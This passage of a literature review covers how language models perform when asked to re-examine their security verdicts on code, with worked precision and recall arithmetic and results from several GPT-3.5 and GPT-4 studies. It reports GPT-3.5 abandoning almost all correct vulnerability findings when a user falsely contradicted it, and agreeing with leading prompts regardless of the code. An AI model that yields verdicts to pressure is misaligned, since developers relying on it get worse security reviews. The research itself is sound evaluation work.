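# Repeated review by language models in vulnerability detection: multi-turn dialogue, self-refinement and their effect on errors

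## How language models are asked to find security flaws more than once

Vulnerability detection is the task of deciding whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Human reviewers and specialised tools have done this for decades. More recently, researchers have tried large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and code and write replies to requests. The simplest way to use one is to paste in some code and ask whether it is vulnerable. The model may report a flaw that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm) or miss one that is (a false negative, or missed flaw).

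An obvious way to try to correct a model's errors is to ask it again. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies that appeared between January 2020 and June 2025, and cites about a dozen in which researchers held some kind of conversation with the model instead of sending one prompt. Whether the extra turns remove more errors than they add depends partly on what counts as an error and how many there were to begin with.

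### What a verdict covers

The simplest verdict is a yes or no on whether the code is vulnerable. *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines detection this way, as a function that returns 1 for vulnerable source code and 0 otherwise. A stricter test requires the model to choose the type of flaw from a list. A test between these two is whether the code has one particular type of flaw. Of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, 156 used the yes/no question, 90 asked for the type and 27 asked about a particular type, with some using more than one. The choice affects the scores, because a model that answers "vulnerable" for an entirely mistaken reason is right on the yes/no test but wrong when it must name the type.

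The types of flaw usually come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could contribute to a vulnerability in certain circumstances. CWE-798, for example, is the use of hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into the source code. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CWE numbers are easy to confuse with CVE numbers, which identify single flaws in real products. The Log4Shell flaw of 2021 is CVE-2021-44228, and Sheng and colleagues list its underlying weaknesses as improper input validation (CWE-20) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400).

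A type label can also be nearly right, because the catalogue is a hierarchy. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* gives its levels, from most abstract to most specific, as pillar, class, base and variant. For example, path traversal (CWE-22), in which a manipulated file path reaches files outside the intended folder, has relative path traversal (CWE-23) and absolute path traversal (CWE-36) as children. If the flaw is CWE-36 and the model answers CWE-22, most people would say it found the flaw. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Tamberg and Bahsi, 2024) asked models to name the CWE type in Java files, and therefore accepted the parent or a child of the correct type, unless the parent was a pillar. It counted any other type as a missed flaw, even if the model was right that the file had a problem.

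The amount of code the model sees also matters. A verdict may concern a line, a function, a file or a whole project, and the largest share of the commonly used test collections labels whole functions. Suppose a function copies data into a fixed block of memory without checking the length, which is dangerous unless every caller checks it first. A model that sees only the function cannot tell whether they do, and asking again about the same function does not supply the missing callers. Sheng and colleagues found few collections that cover whole code repositories, where flaws can depend on several files.

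A language model that reads code without running it is doing a form of static analysis, which *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* defines as examining software for weaknesses without executing it. Conventional static analysis tools apply fixed rules to the code, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) concluded that they are useful for finding real security bugs in large code bases. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what happens. Tamberg and Bahsi expect it to raise fewer false alarms than static analysis but miss more flaws, because a test run reaches only part of the code. A reviewing model that receives test results or static tool warnings has outside evidence, meaning information it did not produce itself. In most forms of repeated review, the model has no outside evidence and works only from the same code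 and its own earlier output.

### Precision, recall and F1

Papers in this literature repeatedly use three scores. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reported. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

In an invented set of 100 files, 20 contain a flaw. A model reports 25 files, 15 of them correctly, so it raises 10 false alarms and misses 5 flawed files. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its F1 is 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85%, because the model also correctly passed 70 sound files. Accuracy overstates how well the model finds flaws, since a model that reported nothing would have an accuracy of 80% and a recall of zero.

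Precision also depends on how rare flaws are in the test set. Kaniewski and colleagues report that 48% of samples are vulnerable in Devign, a widely used collection of C functions, but only 2.9% in the newer PrimeVul. Suppose the invented model still found three quarters of the flaws and raised a false alarm on one sound sample in eight. Among 1,000 PrimeVul functions, it would find about 22 of the 29 flawed ones and wrongly report about 121 others, so its precision would drop from 60% to roughly 15%. Real projects are closer to PrimeVul than to Devign, and somebody, often a volunteer maintainer, has to read every false report.

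### Forms of repeated review

The forms of repeated questioning differ mainly in what the model has already produced when it gets the next question. In staged analysis, the model first describes the program (its purpose, the functions it calls, and the path data takes from input to output) and only then answers whether the code is vulnerable, with its description still in the conversation. This answer is the model's first verdict, so there is no earlier one to correct or make worse. To measure what the stages contribute, a researcher has to ask the direct question about the same code in a separate run and compare the answers.

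After the model gives a verdict, the user can ask follow-up questions, such as where the flaw is, how to fix it, or whether the model is sure. These questions have no fixed form, which makes them the most natural kind of repeated review but also the hardest to compare between studies, because the wording of a question can influence the next answer.

Kaniewski and colleagues use the term self-verification for methods that re-examine the first answer as part of the procedure, and they separate methods that use one model from those that use several. A single model may review its work through self-refinement, commenting on its answer and then rewriting it. The standard form comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses one prompt for the first answer, one for feedback and one for the revision. The feedback prompt asks for comments that propose a concrete change and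 point to the exact phrase at fault. The revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and comments so that the model does not repeat mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of passes, at most four in the paper's experiments, or when the feedback includes a signal to stop.

Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement on seven tasks, none of them security review, and the gains were very uneven. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6% on dialogue responses, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on school mathematics. They attributed the small gain in mathematics to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. A security verdict is more like a mathematics answer than a dialogue response, since it is right or wrong and the mistake may be in a single line.

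Recursive criticism and improvement (RCI) closely resembles self-refinement. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) devised it in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* for software agents that operate web pages, and also tested it on arithmetic and common-sense questions. The model answers, is asked to find problems with its answer, and is then asked to improve the answer based on those problems. In self-refinement, the model is asked for feedback of any kind, including approval, while in RCI it is asked only for faults. Tamberg and Bahsi applied both methods to vulnerability detection and added a short form of each, which merges the comment and the rewrite into one request. The short forms are cheaper and faster because they need two calls to the model instead of three.

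In self-validation, a model judges its existing answer and need not rewrite it. Kaniewski and colleagues describe one version, Zibaeirad and Vieira's "Think & Verify", in which the model first looks for flaws and then reassesses its findings, giving each a confidence score and a severity rating.

When several models, or several copies of one model, take part, the review becomes an exchange between them. In a system by Wang and colleagues, from the same literature review, one model's output goes into another's prompt, with a note that an expert has found something and a request to check again. Eberhardt and Milánkovich paired a controller with an evaluator, which ask each other clarifying questions. Widyasari and colleagues set up a mock court in which language models play a security researcher, the author of the code, a moderator and a review board. Kaniewski and colleagues classify the court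 as an agentic system rather than as self-verification, but the distinction hardly matters for the question of errors, because in each case a model reads an earlier finding and may change whether it is accepted.

A separate model, or a fresh session of the same model, may have an advantage as a reviewer, because models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it is presented as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) builds on this observation and is one of several attempts to move the reviewer out of the conversation that produced the work.

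In self-consistency, which often appears alongside these methods, the model answers the same question several times independently, and the majority answer is chosen. This is not review in the sense used here, because no run receives the output of another.

### Search rounds and checking rounds

Asking a model to look again can have opposite effects, depending on the instruction. In a search round, the model looks for further flaws and can only add findings, so recall and the number of false alarms can rise but not fall. In a checking round, the model judges whether the existing findings are real. It can remove findings but not add any, so it may discard real flaws along with false alarms, and it cannot recover flaws that the first round missed.

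Conventional tools divide the work in the same way. Tamberg and Bahsi describe hybrid systems that run the program to confirm or discard each warning from a static tool. These systems can filter out some false positives, but they will not find flaws that the static tool missed.

In the same invented set of 100 files, a second round that checks the findings might delete 6 false alarms and 3 real findings, while one that searches for more might add 6 false alarms and 3 real findings.

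| | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Missed flaws | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| After a checking round | 12 | 4 | 8 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| After a search round | 18 | 16 | 2 | 53% | 90% | 0.67 |

The reviewers in all three rows have the same F1 but behave very differently. A bank that must not miss a flaw would want the third, while a volunteer with one free evening a week would want the second.

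Many review prompts belong to neither kind. When a prompt asks the model to find problems with an answer, as in RCI, the model can drop a finding it can no longer support or add one it overlooked. If the model gives a yes/no verdict on each piece of code, it does this by changing a yes to a no or a no to a yes. These changes must be counted separately to show which was more common in a round.

### The arithmetic of a second look

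Suppose a model gives yes/no verdicts on a set of files, and C are right and W are wrong. If a second round changes a share *a* of the right verdicts to wrong and a share *b* of the wrong ones to right, C − *a*C + *b*W verdicts are then right. The second round increases the number of right verdicts only if *b*W is greater than *a*C.

Suppose a round of review makes 5% of right verdicts wrong (*a*) and corrects 15% of wrong ones (*b*). If the first answers contain 800 right verdicts and 200 wrong ones, the round spoils 40 and corrects 30, a net loss of 10, even though *b* is three times *a*. With 500 right and 500 wrong, it spoils 25 and corrects 75, a net gain of 50. The results differ only because the first answers were more accurate in the first case.

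The condition can also be written as *b*/*a* > C/W, so the required ratio rises quickly with starting accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls *b* the correction rate and *a* the corruption rate, and calculates that the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate at a starting accuracy of 75%, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a second round that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. A model that answered "no flaw" to every function in PrimeVul would be right 97.1% of the time but find no flaws, and a second round would raise its accuracy only if the correction rate were more than 33 times the corruption rate. Where flaws are rare, accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a second round was worthwhile.

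A model's initial accuracy can affect the outcome of revision more than its skill as a reviewer, although the evidence comes from general question sets, not code review. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had models revise their answers without new information and counted every change. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 right ones. On school mathematics, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 and spoiled 44, raising its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Both models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers, but the smaller one spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, against 5.4% for the larger. The smaller model still gained accuracy because only 230 of its 1,319 initial answers were right, so it had far more answers to correct than to spoil.

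In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a method called CoVe on three hard question sets, correcting 40.8% of its wrong answers and changing 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the formula above, those rates would raise accuracy for any model that starts below about 84% and lower it for any that starts above. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), self-correction raised scores overall, but it changed right answers to wrong ones on up to 2.1% of questions in one benchmark and up to 13.25% in harder ones. These percentages are shares of all questions, not only those the model first got right, so they must be converted before they can be used as *a*.

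On a yes/no test, any change to a wrong verdict corrects it. This is not true when the model must choose among many flaw types. If the code contains a hard-coded password and the model changes its answer from relative path traversal to absolute path traversal, it is still wrong. A change to a wrong answer counts towards *b* only if the new answer is the correct type, whereas a change from the right answer to an unrelated type always counts towards *a*. A reviewer that often changes its answer will therefore do worse on a test that asks for the flaw type than on a yes/no test.

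An overall score such as accuracy shows only the net effect of a round of review, so if the round corrects 100 wrong verdicts and makes 100 correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same. Counting both kinds of change requires comparing the verdicts on each piece of code before and after the round.

Published totals can sometimes limit how many right answers a model could have made wrong during review. Reitich uses an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own work. The review could have made anywhere from 8 right answers wrong, if it repaired none of the 9 original errors, to 17, if it repaired all of them.

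An experiment's design can also fix one of the rates in advance. When Kim and colleagues tested RCI on reasoning questions, they stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the known solution. Correct first answers were therefore never reviewed, so *a* was zero, and accuracy on the school mathematics set rose from 77.95% to 85.43%. Without that stopping rule, RCI matched plain prompting on half of the question sets and did worse on the rest. The rule can't be used to review unfamiliar code, because the correct answer isn't known beforehand.

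Errors in a round that only checks answers have to be counted slightly differently. Reitich notes that a judge which only labels an answer correct or incorrect has not transformed it, so the judge's mistakes are a classifier's false positives and false negatives, not corruptions. These mistakes change the results once somebody acts on the labels, for instance by deleting every finding the judge rejects. In the invented example, the checking round rejected 6 of the 10 false alarms and 3 of the 15 real findings. Those two fractions describe the judge, but they don't account for the 5 flaws it never saw.

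## Early conversations with ChatGPT about vulnerable code

Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers were testing whether a conversation with it found security flaws better than a single question did. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4. In two of the four main studies, the extra turns came before ChatGPT gave its verdict, while in the other two, researchers questioned it about code it had already judged or written. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so the scores below describe outdated versions.

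### Turns before the verdict

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT*, tested staged analysis in two turns. They first gave GPT-4 a function and asked it to describe the code's purpose. They then told it to act as a vulnerability detection system and asked whether the program was buggy, yes or no. In a separate run, they put the code and the same question in a single prompt.

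Their Java set had 1,171 vulnerable and 917 clean functions from NIST's Software Assurance Reference Dataset, a public collection of real flaws and artificial test cases. Their C and C++ set had 1,015 vulnerable and 922 clean functions from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of flaws in released software. The clean C and C++ functions come from patched versions of flawed files, so whether a function is vulnerable can depend on one added check. The researchers also replaced words such as "bad" and "patched" in function names because they would have given the answer away.

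In some prompts they included facts that a parser, a tool that breaks source code into its grammatical parts, had extracted from the function. These were a call sequence, which lists the functions that the code calls in order, and a data-flow description, which states where the value of each variable comes from. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to work these out itself for 20 functions from each set, it overlooked calls nested inside other calls and traced some values to the wrong source.

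| Prompt | Java: flaws found (of 1,171) | Java: clean functions passed (of 917) | Java: accuracy | C/C++: flaws found (of 1,015) | C/C++: clean functions passed (of 922) | C/C++: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 957 | 556 | 72.5% | 1,009 | 2 | 52.2% |
| Direct, with call sequence | 728 | 831 | 74.7% | 646 of 852 | 198 of 791 | 51.4% |
| Direct, with data flow | 661 | 735 | 66.9% | 985 | 32 | 52.5% |
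| Two turns | 1,089 | 375 | 70.1% | 988 | 447 | 74.1% |
| Two turns, with call sequence | 823 | 543 | 65.4% | 728 of 852 | 417 of 791 | 69.7% |
| Two turns, with data flow | 762 | 596 | 65.0% | 623 | 760 | 71.4% |

When asked directly whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, GPT-4 said yes for 920 of the 922 clean ones, and it would have scored slightly better by answering yes every time (52.4%). When it described the function first, it correctly cleared 447 clean functions and missed only 21 more flaws, and precision rose from 52% to 68%. On Java, describing the function first led GPT-4 to find 132 more flaws but raise 181 more false alarms, so accuracy fell slightly.

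The researchers' own checks give little support to the reasoning behind the design, which was that a model should judge code better once it has understood the code's purpose. Five master's students rated 200 of the first-turn descriptions, and nearly 90% scored at least four out of five, so GPT-4 did understand what the functions were for. But when the researchers put a summary of the code into a single prompt instead of using a separate turn, accuracy rose only from 52.2% to 53.1% on C and C++ and fell from 72.5% to 67.1% on Java. If the description had produced the large gain on C and C++, it should have helped in a single prompt too.

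The two-turn form also changed the order, so GPT-4 read the code before the question. Zhang and colleagues suspected that position mattered and tested this in single prompts by moving the extra information around. When a plain question came first and the call sequence came after the code, GPT-4 found 24 of 852 C and C++ flaws and correctly cleared 765 of 791 clean functions. When one added sentence told it to act as a detection system, it found 822 of the flaws but cleared only 29 of the clean functions. At least 1,534 of the 1,643 verdicts on the same code changed between the two prompts.

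Zhang and colleagues also swapped "buggy" for "correct" in the direct question, so that a yes now meant the code was sound. GPT-4 then found 138 of the C and C++ flaws, down from 1,009. They concluded that it guessed from the keyword. The results also fit a simpler habit of saying yes, since GPT-4 answered yes to "buggy" for almost every C and C++ function and to "correct" for 86% of them. Under either explanation, many of the verdicts had little to do with the code, and asking in stages may have helped partly by disrupting this tendency.

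The extracted facts mostly made GPT-4 more likely to call code clean. On Java, adding the call sequence to the direct question cut false alarms from 361 to 86 but raised missed flaws from 214 to 443. This gave the best accuracy of any Java prompt, but F1 on the vulnerable functions fell from 0.77 to 0.73. In the two-turn dialogue, neither kind of fact improved accuracy in either language. Later researchers paired data-flow prompts with a critique step, which the next section covers.

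GPT-4 could also be right for the wrong reason. The researchers asked it to describe 200 flaws that it had found with the plainest prompt, and had the students rate the descriptions. Only 64% of the Java descriptions and 52% of the C and C++ descriptions scored four or five.

In *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) explained each type of flaw to GPT-3.5 before showing it any code, whereas in staged analysis the model writes the extra text itself. They studied smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, often handle money, and cannot be changed after release. Their test set, SmartBugs-curated, has 142 contracts labelled with nine types of flaw, such as arithmetic overflow and missing access control. Every contract has at least one flaw, so the researchers scored each type separately and treated contracts without that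 type as clean.

The researchers first used a single prompt that named the nine flaw types and asked the model to check for them. Averaged over the types, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 51.4% and a precision of 19.7%. GPT-4 had a much higher recall, 88.2%, but its precision was only 22.6%. Most of the flaws the models reported did not exist, and the researchers hoped that more knowledge of the flaw types would help.

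Over nine turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the name, aliases and definition of one vulnerability type at a time, taken from the website of the project that drew up the list, and it replied to each with an acknowledgement. They then showed it a contract and asked for its findings. This did not clearly improve on the single prompt, and scores fell for some types, including arithmetic flaws and unchecked return values.

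Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations, without testing them: the definitions may have overloaded the model with detail, conflicted with what it had already learned, or tied it too closely to specific descriptions and made it worse at recognising other cases. The model may also have run out of space. The version of GPT-3.5 in their main experiment could handle 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and five contracts were already too long for it with the single prompt. Nine definitions and nine acknowledgements would have left even less room for code.

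Their analysis of GPT-4's mistakes suggests another reason, although it concerns a different model from the one they taught. Of the 375 false alarms they sorted by cause, about half came from misunderstanding what a variable or function does in practice. For example, GPT-4 treated the sum of money in a transaction as a number that could overflow, though no account holds nearly enough for that. Another third came from looking for standard protections where none were needed. GPT-4 would report a possible overflow because a contract did not use a library for safe arithmetic, even if the contract did no arithmetic. A definition of overflow does not correct either mistake, because both come from misreading the contract rather than from misunderstanding overflow.

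Small gains would also have been hard to detect. When the researchers ran the same prompt five times on 50 contracts with GPT-4, only 29 contracts received the same findings every time.

In one small experiment, more specific prompts did seem to help GPT-4 find price oracle manipulation, a flaw that lets an attacker feed false prices to a contract. GPT-4 found it in none of five contracts when the prompt gave no hint, in two when the prompt named the flaw, and in all five when the prompt also included a code example. But all five contracts had the flaw, so a model that agreed with whatever flaw the prompt named would also have scored five out of five. The test needed sound contracts to rule this out.

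### Turns after the verdict

Yin (2024), in *Pros and Cons! Evaluating ChatGPT on Software Vulnerability*, tried telling a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) that its verdict was wrong. The test used 724 vulnerable and 12,701 clean functions from Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ code from 348 open-source projects. The first prompt asked whether the code had a vulnerability and told the model to answer "no" if it was uncertain. GPT-3.5 did badly, with a recall of 12.7% and a precision of 9.1%. These scores correspond to 92 flaws found, 632 missed, about 920 false alarms and about 11,780 clean functions passed.

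Whenever GPT-3.5's first verdict was right, Yin then sent a prompt asserting the opposite and recorded whether the model changed its answer. If the model apologised and asked for more information, Yin still counted the verdict as kept. On vulnerable functions, GPT-3.5 withdrew 91 of its 92 correct findings. These findings covered 42 flaw types, and the one it kept was the only correct finding of its type.

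ChatGPT changed its verdicts less often on clean functions. For most flaw types, it changed between 4.3% and 40% of its correct verdicts, and it changed none of the 15 correct verdicts across three small types. Yin gives ranges instead of a total, so the number of correct verdicts that became wrong could be anywhere from about 500 to 4,700.

The results table leaves out functions that GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly at first, so the correction rate *b* is unknown. We can still use the corruption rate *a* to work out how high *b* would have to be for contradicting the model to improve its results. On vulnerable functions *a* was 99%, but the model had so few correct findings to lose that correcting 92 of its 632 misses, about 15%, would have raised recall. On clean functions, correct verdicts outnumbered false alarms by almost 13 to 1, so accuracy would have fallen once *a* passed 7.8%, even if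 contradicting the model had removed every false alarm.

A rough estimate for all the functions together assumes that GPT-3.5 gave way equally often whether it was right or wrong. This is plausible because in both cases the model says "no" and the user insists there is a flaw. On that assumption, contradiction would have removed about 910 of the 920 false alarms, but accuracy would still have fallen overall if more than about 7% of the "no" verdicts changed. Most of Yin's range for clean functions lies above 7%, so a user who routinely told this model it was wrong would probably have ended up with worse answers, and at best with slightly better ones.

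Yin took the reversals as a sign that ChatGPT lacked confidence in its verdicts, above all on vulnerable functions. The gap between the two groups may instead come from the first prompt, which instructed GPT-3.5 to answer "no" if it was uncertain. Since a user's flat contradiction is a reason to be uncertain, changing a "yes" to a "no" would follow that instruction, and the reverse would go against it. Yin did not repeat the test without the instruction, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

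*Fight Fire with Fire* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder case for the model, in which it reviewed its own code. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to complete 52 unfinished programs and make sure the results had no vulnerabilities. Earlier researchers had designed each program so that a careless completion would introduce a particular flaw. Of the 48 completions that ran, 13 had a flaw, according to a scan with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, whose results three experienced developers then checked by hand.

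Next they asked GPT-3.5 to check the completions, using three forms of question. In the direct question, they asked it to label the code vulnerable or non-vulnerable. In the guiding question, they stated that the code had vulnerabilities and asked whether this was true. In the test-report form, they asked for a report that checked the code for vulnerabilities and gave a conclusion. In a smaller experiment, they reversed the guiding question, stating that the code had no vulnerabilities. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated score of a reviewer that reports every program as vulnerable.

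| Form of question | Flaws found (of 13) | False alarms (of 35 clean programs) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 100% | 8% | 0.14 |
| Guiding: "has vulnerabilities" | 10 | 31 | 24% | 77% | 0.37 |
| Guiding: "no vulnerabilities" | 7 | 11 | 39% | 54% | 0.45 |
| Test report | 11 | 23 | 32% | 85% | 0.47 |
| Reporting every program | 13 | 35 | 27% | 100% | 0.43 |

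The test-report form had the highest recall and F1 of the forms Yu and colleagues tried, but its F1 was barely higher than that of reporting every program as vulnerable, and the guiding question's F1 was lower than that baseline. When told that the code had vulnerabilities, GPT-3.5 agreed for 31 of the 35 clean programs (89%) and only 10 of the 13 flawed ones (77%), so its agreement did not help identify flawed programs. Reversing the statement removed 20 false alarms but caused the model to miss 3 more real flaws. Yu and colleagues still preferred the original wording for development work because they thought catching flaws was more important than avoiding false alarms.

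Neutral changes in wording had much less effect. When the researchers rephrased the direct question without changing its meaning, GPT-3.5 found two flaws instead of one and still raised no false alarms.

The test-report form led in the main results, which come from runs at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's replies least random. Over five runs at temperature 0.8, it fell slightly behind the guiding question, with an average precision of 25% against 27% and an average F1 of 0.38 against 0.40. Both F1 averages are lower than the F1 of reporting everything as vulnerable.

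The name "test report" is also misleading, because GPT-3.5 did not run any tests. It wrote the inputs, the expected results and the code's supposed outputs itself, so the report was not outside evidence. In one of the study's general programming tasks, GPT-3.5 checked a correct function for adding up the cubes of the first few even numbers. It gave the expected output as 216, then worked out the sum beside it and got 288, the right answer. It also gave 288 as the function's output, and concluded that the function had failed. Across the study's code-generation tasks, the test-report form found at most 12% of the incorrect programs in any set. The much higher recall on security may have come from the wording, since a request to check for any vulnerabilities prompts the model to list some, as a search round does.

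The developers judged GPT-3.5's explanations correct for all 11 real flaws it found with the test-report form and for 9 of the 10 it found with the guiding question. Some of its false alarms, however, rested on claims that anyone could refute by reading the code. For example, one completion removed an email address from a mailing list. It passed the address to the database separately from the command, which is the standard protection against SQL injection (CWE-89), where input text becomes part of a database command. When asked the guiding question, GPT-3.5 reported that the code inserted the address directly into the command.

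If handing over code that was supposed to be safe counts as a first verdict of "no flaw", that verdict was right for 35 programs and wrong for 13. A second look could therefore improve accuracy only if the correction rate (the share of wrong verdicts fixed) was more than 2.7 times the corruption rate (the share of right verdicts overturned). The correction rate was 85% and the corruption rate 66% with the test-report form, compared with 77% and 89% with the guiding question. If a developer had accepted every label, the share of right verdicts would have fallen from 73% to 48% with the test-report form and to 29% with the guiding question. Only the direct question would have increased the number of right verdicts, from 35 to 36.

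Yu and colleagues call it a self-contradictory hallucination when ChatGPT writes supposedly safe code and later judges it vulnerable. They borrow the term from research on models that write two contradictory sentences in the same context. The direct question produced one such case, the test-report form produced 34, and the guiding question produced 41. The researchers note that these contradictions leave a developer unsure whether to trust the model as a programmer or as a reviewer.

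The number of contradictions is a poor measure of reliability, however, because every flaw that the model reports in its own code counts as a contradiction, even when the flaw is real. Of the 34 contradictions with the test-report form, 11 were correct findings. The direct question produced the fewest contradictions because GPT-3.5 almost always approved its own work, including 12 of the 13 flawed programs. Yu and colleagues suggest collecting contradictions to train the model further. Such training would need to reward the correct label for each program, because a model could avoid contradicting itself by never reporting a flaw.

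### What carries over to newer models

The researchers disagreed about how long their results would last. Zhang and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for later versions of ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues expected theirs to remain useful. They argued that a new version often understands text better in general without improving much at a specific task, and that other companies train their models in similar ways.

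Two of the studies compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. On smart contracts, GPT-4 found far more of the flaws, but its precision was about the same. When Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4, 15 of its 49 completions had a flaw. The direct question found 4 of them with 5 false alarms, and the guiding question found 12 with 23 false alarms. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on both questions, but its F1 of 0.48 on the guiding question was about what it would have scored by reporting every completion as flawed (0.47). The published counts and scores for GPT-4's test reports contradict each other, so those results cannot be compared. The two models were released close together, so the difference between them is little evidence about models released years later.

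Some of the limits in these experiments came from the technology of the time. Yin left out functions of more than 2,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed on contracts larger than about 33 kilobytes. The models therefore judged short pieces of code, often without their callers. Researchers have given 2026 models much more of the surrounding program, as a later section describes. *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's precision and recall dropped significantly when it moved from short synthetic programs to real projects, where missed flaws were the larger problem. GPT-4 succeeded in one real case that ChatGPT got wrong.

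Repeating the old experiments with a new model would not give a clean comparison, because the test sets have been public for years and a recent model may have seen the code and its labels in training. Yu and colleagues checked GPT-3.5 for this effect by comparing its results on test sets released before and after its training data ended, and found them similar. Their check does not cover newer models, which were trained on later data.

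Sensitivity to wording is the finding most worth checking in newer models. Zhang and colleagues reversed the question and Yu and colleagues reversed the statement, and in both cases many verdicts changed although the code had not. Both tests are easy to repeat because they need no new code, but a model that has memorised the right answers would pass them, so only a failure would be informative. The size of the effect in 2023 can't be assumed to hold for newer models, and neither can the rate at which GPT-3.5 gave in to contradiction. Yin recorded how often contradiction made a right verdict wrong but not how often it made a wrong one right, so even for GPT-3.5 the net effect is an estimate.

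## Criticise-and-improve prompts on the Juliet Java test files

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of how data moved through a function. In the same year, Khare, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities*, had GPT-4 work out the data flow itself and then asked it whether its analysis was correct. In 2024, Tamberg and Bahsi had GPT-4 Turbo look for problems in its own answers and then improve them. On artificial test files, both kinds of review removed many false alarms and usually lost few real findings. The effect depended heavily on the opening prompt, the model and the code.

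### Asking GPT-4 whether its analysis was correct

The data-flow prompt of Khare and colleagues imitates a common method of static analysis. GPT-4 had to list the sources (places where outside input enters the code), the sinks (operations where hostile input could do damage, such as running a system command) and the sanitisers (checks that make the input safe). It then had to list every path from a source to a sink that passed no sanitiser, and give a verdict on one named CWE type. In the version with self-reflection, Khare and colleagues then asked whether the analysis was correct, and GPT-4 had to reply with a yes or no, a reason and a final verdict.

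They ran both versions on 1,478 to 2,000 pieces of code from each of five collections. The OWASP and Juliet collections contain artificial programs for testing security tools. CVEFixes contains functions from real open-source projects, before and after a security fix. Each cell below gives GPT-4's score with the data-flow prompt alone, then after self-reflection.

| Collection | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
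|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Java (artificial) | 57% → 73% | 55% → 67% | 100% → 96% | 0.71 → 0.79 |
| Juliet Java (artificial) | 68% → 85% | 62% → 83% | 97% → 89% | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Juliet C/C++ (artificial) | 57% → 90% | 53% → 87% | 98% → 92% | 0.69 → 0.89 |
| CVEFixes Java (real) | 52% → 62% | 41% → 49% | 58% → 16% | 0.48 → 0.24 |
| CVEFixes C/C++ (real) | 53% → 51% | 51% → 51% | 80% → 16% | 0.62 → 0.25 |

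On the artificial C and C++ programs, the published scores imply that GPT-4 raised false alarms on more than 80% of the clean programs at first and on about 13% after self-reflection. Self-reflection removed only a few correct findings.

On the real C and C++ functions, self-reflection cut GPT-4's true positives by four fifths. Precision stayed at 51%, so false positives must also have fallen by about four fifths. Discarding 80% of the model's findings at random would have worked equally well.

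On the real Java functions, the rise in accuracy from 52% to 62% is misleading because recall fell sharply. The published scores imply that about 38% of those functions were vulnerable, so a model that always answered "no" would also have been right about 62% of the time.

Khare and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing context. A CVEFixes sample is a single function, which often uses variables and functions from elsewhere in the project. When GPT-4 had to check its analysis of such a function, it often replied that it needed more code and settled on "not vulnerable". Asking for more code was sensible, but the format allowed only a yes or a no, so this counted as a missed flaw when the function was vulnerable. The problem did not appear with the artificial programs, which are mostly self-contained.

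Staged analysis, which used four calls to the model, one for each part of the data-flow analysis, did no better than a single call.

In a 2024 revision of the paper, Khare and colleagues left self-reflection out of their comparison of prompts, which changed how GPT-4 ranked against CodeQL. With self-reflection, GPT-4 had a higher F1 than CodeQL on the OWASP programs (0.79 against 0.74). In the revision, with the data-flow prompt alone, GPT-4 scored lower (0.69 against 0.72).

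### The Juliet files and the scoring

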